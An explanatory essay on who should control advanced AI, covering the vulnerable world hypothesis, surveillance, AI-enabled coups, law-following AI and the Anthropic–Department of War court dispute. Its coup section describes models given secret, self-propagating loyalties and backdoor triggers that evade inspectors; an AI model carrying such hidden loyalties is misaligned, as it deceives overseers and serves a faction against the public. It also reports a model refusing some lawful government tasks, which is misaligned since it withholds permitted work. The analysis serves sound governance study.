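Bostrom finds milder remedies too weak to work in general. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help surprisingly little. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill somewhere between a million people and everyone alive, but nobody knows how many. That range spans about thirteen doublings of the death toll, and halving the number of would-be killers offsets only one. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

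That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or call the police. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

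These powers go far beyond setting rules for a technology. The government would operate the surveillance system itself. Bostrom also suggests that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons after making every state give them up, which would give it exclusive use of them.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom treats the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in favour that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether the world should build the panopticon, all things considered.

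He says little about tyranny because he thinks the danger is already well known. He does warn that better methods of control could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, its leaders might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also describes a surveillance system that a government builds but leaves mostly unused as "turnkey totalitarianism", and considers it a risk even if nobody intends to activate it fully.

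Bostrom argues for considering such a system anyway because it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react. He adds that a careful project in calm times could prevent a worse one in a crisis, and that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates.

An invader can take over a system designed in calm times for benign purposes, as the German occupiers did with the Dutch population register within a few years of its design. Requiring several parties to consent gives little protection against an invader who can arrest all of them.

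The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more hopeful about safeguards. He thinks designers have barely tried to make surveillance protect liberty, because most systems have developed with little outside oversight. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet such companies seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. But Apple can't imprison people, and police in Xinjiang used data from phones and cameras to decide whom to detain, so good technical design may matter less than who can make arrests.

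### Tabarrok's reply

In a 2022 essay, Maxwell Tabarrok argued that a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely, even if some technologies would by default destroy the civilization that invents them. He set aside freedom and privacy and judged surveillance, Bostrom's remedy, only by whether it would prevent disasters.

Tabarrok argues from history that only states have come close to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodians, and the Soviet Union and Communist China together probably killed more than 100 million people.

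The Soviet and Chinese figure is similar to Rummel's and probably too high for the same reasons. None of these cases killed 15 percent of the world's population. Even Rummel's highest total for the whole twentieth century, 262 million, is less than a tenth of the century's average world population. A larger problem is that Bostrom's hypothesis concerns technologies that nobody has invented yet. Private groups have never devastated civilisation, but no technology has yet made that easy for them.

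Tabarrok's argument about motives depends less on past death tolls. A government responsible for preventing every man-made catastrophe must first stay in power. He expects at least 15 percent of people to strongly resent and resist such a government, so killing the dissenters could itself be a catastrophe large enough to meet Bostrom's threshold. Leaders would also have reason to blame unpopular groups for hardship.

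He expects such a government to block harmless inventions too. Economic growth creates newly rich people who want political influence, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe, so rulers who want to keep their positions would rather avoid growth. But the government would still want nuclear weapons, AI and anything else that kept it stronger than its subjects. It would therefore search for technologies that could destroy civilization while preventing others from developing defences.

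Finally, nothing would keep a world government working on its original task. Governments already subsidise farming and fossil fuels at the public's expense because well-organised groups benefit. Tabarrok thinks a world government would do this more, since it could spread the cost over billions of people, each with little reason to pay attention.

The weakest step is from resentment to mass execution, because close surveillance can replace killing, as it has in Xinjiang. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about a state with immensely powerful AI. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom's paper does not assume the government has such AI.

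There is better evidence that governments seek dangerous technologies. The Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. But its leaders feared the United States, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. It might still fear rebellion, but that might be a weaker motive for building weapons that could also kill its rulers.

### Weapons and antidotes

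Tabarrok proposes inventing protections instead. Vaccines, better masks or a stronger immune system could defeat an engineered disease without anyone watching every laboratory. He argues that if each dangerous invention has an antidote, and nobody can tell in advance which inventions are dangerous, it is safer to develop many inventions at once.

Suppose an urn holds ten balls, where one is a weapon and another is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the weapon comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, the two often come out together, so the weapon comes first only about 28 percent of the time. Faster drawing also shortens the wait for an antidote when the weapon comes first.

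One commenter replied that discovering an antidote does not put it into use. An attacker might need to release a virus only once, while defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to people everywhere. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on costs. Countering a virus that costs $5 per infection, for example, might take a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. He would count something as an antidote only if it were cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon when both arrived together. This definition answers the objection, but it doesn't show that every weapon has such an antidote, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may not have one.

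Tabarrok's own arithmetic also shows a risk of inventing faster. If humanity has made a billion inventions so far, he calculates, a 0.007 percent chance of catastrophe from every 100,000 inventions would still have left us an even chance of surviving until now. At that rate, a world that made 3 billion inventions a year would have only about a 12 percent chance of getting through a single year. The true risk could be far lower, or zero, but faster invention would bring any catastrophic technology sooner, as well as its antidote.

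Commenters also objected that Tabarrok had overstated Bostrom's position by writing that, if Bostrom is right, even a small credence in the hypothesis requires constant surveillance of everyone on earth. Bostrom never claims this. Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was sloppy, but he pointed to the summary at the start of the paper, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". That sentence explains why so many readers take the paper as a recommendation, but it describes only what general protection would require, and Bostrom doesn't say that the world should accept such surveillance.

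Another commenter suggested that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only for certain activities and for a limited time. Tabarrok replied that this works only if people have a reliable way to take back those surveillance powers afterwards. He thought Bostrom had not offered one.

They disagree much less about rules and licences. Bostrom's more practical suggestions include background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone own a machine that makes it. Tabarrok accepts that international monitoring has restrained nuclear weapons and that similar policing might reduce the most obvious risks. But he warns that even a narrow ban can backfire. For example, if governments outlawed a cheaper way of enriching uranium, North Korea would ignore the ban while companies that wanted to run power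 stations obeyed it.

### Caplan on lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan had already described unification as a possible danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked why twentieth-century totalitarian regimes ended and whether future ones could last.

Caplan argues that these regimes failed mainly at succession. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, but Stalin and Mao held power until they died, even while millions starved. Their successors relaxed the system, largely because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime that cuts off contact with those countries can't borrow their ideas, and over time it falls so far behind that they could overthrow it.

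A world government would remove this dilemma. Officials would have no freer country to envy, and the regime could stagnate without losing ground to a rival. Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make tyranny last longer, because these regimes had little trouble controlling the public. Secret doubters within the party were the danger to them. He worries more about brain scans that could expose those doubters and drugs that could extend a dictator's life.

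He then estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |

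Caplan admits that this is guesswork, because he has very few regimes to learn from and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. North Korea fits his theory poorly, because the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice while South Korea grew rich next door. This suggests that a totalitarian regime can solve the succession problem without ruling the world, at least for several decades.

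Caplan doesn't seem very alarmed by his own estimate. He wrote in a 2008 Econlib post that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that world government should also be avoided because people unhappy with its policies could not move to another country.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but might decay, and then no free country would remain outside it. He also doubted that a country with a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to conquer the rest.

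Caplan's general advice for new technologies is to leave individuals free and scrutinize governments heavily. That is reasonable for medicines that extend life, but it would be disastrous for "easy nukes", which would let one person destroy a city. He acknowledges that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he argues that people have often exaggerated such dangers, and that "total war" on a problem has sometimes killed more people than the problem would have.

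### Buterin's defensive approach

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a way to reduce the danger from small groups without concentrating power. He set it out in "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin complained that too many plans, from both AI enthusiasts and people who fear AI, give a small group "extreme and opaque power", according to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained.

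Buterin calls his approach "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, especially ones they can use without relying on a central authority. Examples are air filters that remove viruses, vaccines, secure software and tools for checking doubtful claims. He argues that freedom does better where defence is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent.

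Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, but he thinks this can't fully solve the problem, since some weapons may always be easier to make than to defend against. Buterin draws confidence from past successes, such as repairing damage to the ozone layer. Those solutions came years after the damage began, and a fast-spreading engineered disease might not leave that much time.

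Nielsen raises a different problem, which is that markets provide too little safety. If a company installs filters that stop an epidemic, most of the people it saves are not its customers. Governments could pay for such defences while adding very little to their power to kill, because an air filter in a school can't be used as a weapon. Some defensive research is riskier, because better methods of making vaccines may also help someone make a pathogen.

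Buterin does not rule out emergency powers. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he wrote that if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's large-scale computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

### A break-even example

Whether government control saves lives depends on how much it reduces one danger and adds to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance each decade of a private disaster that kills 100 million people. If government control halves that chance, it saves an expected million lives per decade:

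0.5 × 2% × 100 million = 1 million

But the same powers might also make a government more likely to kill 100 million people. If they add more than one percentage point per decade to that chance, control costs more lives than it saves. The general break-even point is

*s* = *r* × *p* × *N* ÷ *S*

where *p* is the chance of a private disaster, *N* is the number of people it would kill, *r* is the share of that risk that control removes, and *S* is the number of people a murderous government would kill. Control saves lives only if it adds less than *s* to the chance of state killing.

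| Change to the example | Break-even point per decade |
|---|---|
| None | 1 percentage point |
| Control removes a tenth of the private risk, not half | 0.2 points |
| The chance of a private disaster is 0.2%, not 2% | 0.1 points |
| State killing would take 25 million lives | 4 points |
| State killing would take 1 billion lives | 0.1 points |

The chance of a private disaster is probably the hardest input to estimate. No private group has killed 100 million people in the eight decades since 1945, but there would have been a one in twenty chance of this even if the risk had been 31 percent per decade. The technology has also changed since then. Nielsen points out that the vulnerable world hypothesis isn't testable in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. He thinks belief in it depends heavily on professional background, since physicists and chemists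 have seen simple ingredients produce astonishing effects, while economists have different intuitions.

Researchers can test a narrow measure such as the screening of DNA orders, so its effect is easier to estimate than that of a worldwide panopticon, which nobody could test in the same way without building it. A team at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 filled the order. The team's test showed that the existing screening was easy to evade, but it can't show how many attacks better screening would prevent.

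History is more helpful on killing by governments, since it shows roughly how often they do it and which kinds of government are most likely to. But the calculation needs the *additional* risk from a particular new power, and nobody has isolated that risk even for the Dutch register.

As a rough guide, Caplan's 25 percent chance of lasting tyranny under a single world government comes to about 0.3 percentage points per decade if spread evenly over a thousand years. That is below the break-even point if the regime would kill 100 million people, but above it if the regime would kill a billion or if centuries of oppression count as well as deaths.

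Stronger global governance might also prevent wars between states. If nuclear war has a one in a thousand chance each year and would kill 300 million people, halving that risk would save another 1.5 million expected lives per decade and raise the break-even point from 1 percentage point per decade to 2.5. But governments may keep their powers after the danger has passed. If the private threat lasted three decades and the powers lasted ten decades, the original break-even point would fall from 1 percentage point per decade to 0.3.

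The numbers can't settle the argument over a global surveillance state, because plausible inputs give opposite answers. They are more useful for judging modest controls. A licensing scheme for DNA suppliers that removed a tenth of the risk from private groups would save lives on balance unless it added 0.2 percentage points per decade to the chance that a government kills 100 million people. It is hard to see how a list of approved suppliers could add that much risk.

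## Would the checks on governments survive advanced AI?

Advanced AI threatens one of the oldest checks on rulers, their need for other people. Soldiers, clerks and taxpayers can refuse to cooperate, but AI that takes over their work will refuse only if somebody has designed it to. Courts and elections could continue but lose much of their force, because they depend on officials who enforce rulings and accept results.

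### Why rulers needed people

Hobbes was right that rulers draw their strength from their subjects. This dependence gave subjects some leverage. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to summon it because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. Its members used the opportunity to limit his powers.

Officials and workers can also check a government by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The army would not fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank would not pay out money on his authority, and a general strike stopped the trains. Kapp gave up four days after taking the city.

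One person's refusal usually achieves much less. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison, and other officers led his army into the city, where soldiers killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people.

People also seem readier to defend their own government than to protect strangers. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any man who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. More dropped out during the day, but the battalion still shot about 1,500 people. Human refusal may therefore be a better check on seizures of power than on the killing of a minority.

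If machines did a government's fighting, administration and production, it would need neither its subjects' taxes nor its officials' consent. An order can split a human army because soldiers react differently, and a few refusals can encourage more. But copies of one AI model would mostly react to an order in the same way, so either nearly all of them would obey or nearly all would refuse.

### AI-enabled coups

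In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. The AI they have in mind would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

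The simplest danger is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots will then obey illegal orders, even though no one was planning a coup when the army bought them.

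An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to give the next generation a secret loyalty to him or her. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and an army could eventually buy some of them. Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so part of this mechanism exists. Inspectors whose technology was well behind the company's could find a hidden loyalty very hard to detect.

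A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. Using millions of expert-level AI systems, it could hack into the army's existing robots, or design weapons without employing anyone who might talk to a journalist. It might not need to defeat the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the other forces did not intervene.

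Heads of companies are therefore as much a part of the danger as heads of state. A president can openly demand loyal machines by citing legal authority over the army, while a company head has better opportunities to build in loyalty secretly. Keeping AI in private hands would not restore the old check, since a company can also replace its employees with AI.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to write similar rules into their contracts with governments. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, security that even senior executives cannot bypass, and sharing the most capable models with several independent bodies. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. They also advise governments against centralising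 AGI development in a single government-directed programme unless this is needed to reduce other risks.

The authors accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. They think it is best to adopt the safeguards early, while leaders don't yet know who will hold the advantage and so still have reason to restrain one another. Buying from several suppliers helps only if their systems would react differently to an illegal order. If a government makes every supplier promise the same obedience, having several adds little protection.

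### Would an independent ruler be cruel?

A ruler who no longer needs other people is freer to be cruel, but doesn't necessarily have more reason to be. Depending on people can even cause repression. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which people hide their real opinions from a dictator, who then can't tell who is loyal and has reason to fear everyone. A ruler with perfectly loyal machines would have less to fear from the public and so less reason to terrorise it.

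Generosity might also cost a ruler little. Suppose an automated economy produced $500,000 per person each year, an invented figure. A ruler could give everyone $25,000 a year and keep 95 percent of the output.

Oil offers a rough test, because it lets governments fund themselves without taxing their citizens. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and secure public jobs, but foreign workers, who make up most of the population in both countries, have far weaker rights. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family became rich from oil while much of the population stayed poor. How rulers treat people whose taxes they don't need seems to depend heavily on who the rulers are and whom they regard as part of the nation. Even these governments still depend on human soldiers and police.

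Some of the worst killers did not act from insecurity alone. The Nazis used trains and guards to murder Jews in the middle of a war, when they were short of workers. Chae found that autocracies with stronger armies killed more civilians, which also counts against the hopeful view that secure governments kill less. But those autocracies were fighting rebels, so they still had something to fear.

A secure ruler might be less likely to kill in any given year but could stay in power far longer. Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes softened after their founders died because senior officials wanted a freer life. AI officials would have no such wish unless someone gave it to them. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders might use AI to hold power indefinitely. People would then depend on the goodwill of one ruler, and later that ruler's heirs, whom they could not remove.

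### The cost of watching everyone

Surveillance also used to require many people. One estimate from early 2026 puts the cost of having AI monitor every security camera in the United States at about $30 billion a year. It assumes 100 million cameras, with AI examining one picture from each every ten seconds. It also assumes that each picture uses 1,000 tokens, the small units into which a model divides text or images, and that a million tokens cost 10 cents, roughly the price of a good open model at the time.

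The arithmetic is right. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera would supply 3.15 million pictures, or 3.15 billion tokens, at a cost of $315. For all the cameras:

100 million × $315 = $31.5 billion

The accompanying forecast is less certain than the estimate. It assumes the price of a given level of AI ability will fall tenfold every year, which would reduce the cost to about $3 million by 2030. If prices fell only threefold a year, the cost in 2030 would be about $390 million, still a small sum for a national government.

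The estimate also covers only the cost of analyzing the pictures. Shops and homeowners own most of the cameras, so a government would have to obtain, transmit and store the pictures. Matching faces to names would add to the cost, and one picture every ten seconds would miss a good deal of what happens.

Even so, AI would cost less than a tenth as much as paying people to watch the cameras. If one person could watch 50 screens, 100 million cameras would need 2 million people on duty at all times. With 40-hour weeks, that would take 8.4 million employees, whose wages would come to $420 billion a year at $50,000 each. Using AI would also avoid the risk that some of those employees would object or tell their families what they were seeing. Somebody would still have to act on the results, as a huge workforce did in Xinjiang, but robots might one day do that too.

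### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, one way to preserve the check provided by their ability to refuse orders is to build AI that can also refuse. The lawyers Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. An agent would refuse any order to violate core parts of constitutional or criminal law, whoever gave it. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

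Earlier scholars imagined translating laws into computer code, which works poorly for rules that depend on words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law already does with corporations, which are also not people.

Having AI agents refuse criminal orders has an advantage over punishing the crimes afterwards, because nobody can imprison an AI agent, and an American president can pardon people who commit federal crimes on the president's behalf. The promise of a pardon or the threat of a court martial would not change what a well-designed agent does. If all the copies refused together, a ruler would face a whole army doing what the Chinese general Xu Qinxian did in 1989, when he refused to lead his troops into Beijing to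 enforce martial law.

But an AI agent can judge an order only by the facts it has. A government could divide an illegal project among agents so that none of them knew its purpose, as the Manhattan Project did with most of its workers. It could also lie to them, for example by saying that a village was a military base. Agents would need some way to check what they were told and to share information with each other.

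It also matters who decides what the law means. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning, was not torture under American law. An AI interrogator that accepted the government's interpretation would have waterboarded prisoners, while one that refused because of its own reading of the law would have overruled the officials responsible, which is a lot of power to give a machine. One compromise is to have AI agents refuse only flagrantly illegal orders, roughly as human soldiers must. Courts would then have to judge many doubtful orders, often after the harm was done.

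The proposal is weakest where the law permits the abuse. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, so a law-following agent would have helped to find them. In the occupied Netherlands, the ruling authority decreed that Jews must register, and an agent that always followed the law in force would have processed the forms.

American law also leaves much room for surveillance. People generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company such as a bank. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for records of where a person's phone has been, but agencies can buy some location data from brokers without a warrant. Until recently, governments were limited in what they could do with such data because they lacked the staff to read it all.

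Law-following AI would therefore protect people better against a coup, which is illegal almost by definition, than against persecution that a legislature has approved. Legislators could tighten the law before agencies adopt the technology. Alternatively, AI could have ethical limits that go beyond the law, but somebody would have to choose them. In 2026 an AI company and the American military fought in court over such limits.

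### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute was over the terms on which the government bought AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

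That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Judge Rita Lin set out the company's reasons in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

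The department objected to giving a private company a veto over military operations. Its research chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that a company may decline military business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. He thinks people accountable to the public should decide how the country fights.

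This is a serious objection even for someone who shares Anthropic's worries about surveillance. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not he was right, he made that decision as a private citizen during a war, and voters could not remove him.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

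The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The department made the designation formal on 3 March. A day later Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

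### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
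| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals judges accepted as reasonable Lin's finding that there was no bad motive, but held that the broader law did not require a bad motive. Lin and the appeals judges also reviewed different measures. Lin considered the ban on all business with military contractors, which went well beyond choosing another supplier.

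They disagreed more directly about the government's reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the department kept giving it work, and the department acted only when the contract talks failed, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports. Lin relied on the department's own memorandum, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She also thought officials who truly feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude or kept discussing its newer Mythos model.

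Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the ban, but it does less to explain why ending the contract was not enough. The majority answered that the department could reasonably prefer an outright ban to a slow review of every system that used Claude.

The judges also seem to disagree about what Anthropic could control. Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Katsas stressed that the company trains restrictions into its models and that these had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. In one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Both judges can be right, because a model trained to refuse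 some tasks can still refuse them after delivery, even if its maker never touches it again. The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows words such as "sabotage". Otherwise the government could label any contractor a security risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked.

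On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion from defence work was then still in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocked the government's wider measures.

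### Courts, contracts and companies as checks

Courts protected Anthropic, but slowly and incompletely. Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the defence exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges have often deferred to the executive in wartime, when the historical record also gives the most reason to worry.

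The two courts decided how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its demands, and neither had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Even if Anthropic had won on every point, the department could still have bought another company's model for either purpose.

The contract was a weak check even before the dispute. If Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, officials could have broken the terms without its knowledge. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends enforcing such terms technically, which would be a stronger check, but the appeals judges counted built-in restrictions in the government's favour. A developer that builds its limits into the system therefore has more reason to fear the label than one that relies on the contract alone.

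Seventeen former security officials from both parties' administrations supported a rehearing for a similar reason. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if the department could respond to any safeguard it disliked with a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Anthropic showed that a company can refuse a government and survive. The appeals court noted reports that the company's value had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A small supplier with one large military customer could not have taken the same risk. Refusal also achieves little if rivals step in, much as other officers replaced Xu. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

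OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break and has since published limits that sound much like Anthropic's. It says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms add little protection if they only restate the law. If they forbid anything the law allows, the department has accepted from OpenAI something close to what it punished Anthropic for demanding.

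A government would find it harder to ignore a joint refusal by the leading AI companies than a refusal by one, at least for tasks that need the best models. But for monitoring camera footage, a government can download an open model that is good enough and run it on its own computers, where no company can veto its use.

Congress could address both sides' main concerns by prohibiting mass surveillance with AI and requiring military systems to refuse plainly illegal orders. Officials could then no longer complain that a private company was setting the limits, and companies would not have to defend those limits alone. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Such a law would also make it much safer to sign a contract allowing "all lawful uses." Enforcing it would still require inspectors with access to classified systems, because suppliers and courts cannot enforce limits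 on uses they never learn about.

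## Who should control advanced AI, according to those who study its governance?

Researchers who study AI governance mostly fear concentrated power in anyone's hands, and few argue from the record of mass killing by states. Hardly any would leave advanced AI to unregulated companies or give it to a single government without strong safeguards. They disagree about whether a government should develop the technology itself or only set rules for those who do.

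| Design | Degree of government control | Main protection against state abuse | Main protection against private danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Operation, and probably exclusive use of the best models | A board with legal powers, audits and dissent channels | No private competitors at the frontier |
| A joint project of several democracies | Shared operation | Member governments can block one another | No private competitors at the frontier |
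| Companies with owners around the world | Setting rules and licensing | Investors who would lose money if a government seized the company | Safety rules, and the power to halt development |
| Private development under current laws | Setting rules | Companies stay independent of the government | Disclosure, audits and fines |
| An international limit on training | Setting rules, with close monitoring | Foreign inspectors | Nobody may train above the limit |

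### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people are free only where a strong state faces an equally strong society. If the state is much stronger, its rulers do as they like, and if it is too weak, people live at the mercy of feuds, local bosses and rigid custom. In the corridor between the two, officials and citizens keep competing, which makes both stronger. A country can therefore lose its freedom if the state's power grows faster than society's, even if society doesn't weaken.

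*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* considers how AGI could upset this balance from inside the government. AI could take over decisions that officials now make using their own judgement, so agencies would depend less on front-line staff and more on whoever designs their systems. It could also change how voters' wishes reach the government. Either change could make a government more competent or more oppressive.

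The danger of a weak state gets less attention. Samuel Hammond, one of that paper's three authors, argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* that slow governments will by default break up or shrink to a few core tasks. His co-author Justin Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that criminals could use AI to outmaneuver a government that adopts it too slowly, while one that adopts it too fast may end up with a surveillance state. Good software alone also does not make a government capable. In one trial, a fraud-detection system flagged companies that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

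The corridor is a useful corrective for anyone who worries about only one of these dangers. But nobody can measure how close a country is to either side, so people who accept the theory can still disagree about nearly every policy. The corridor also doesn't easily describe an outcome in which AI strengthens both the government and a few companies while everyone else loses influence, because a trillion-dollar company is not what Acemoglu and Robinson mean by a strong society.

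### One national project

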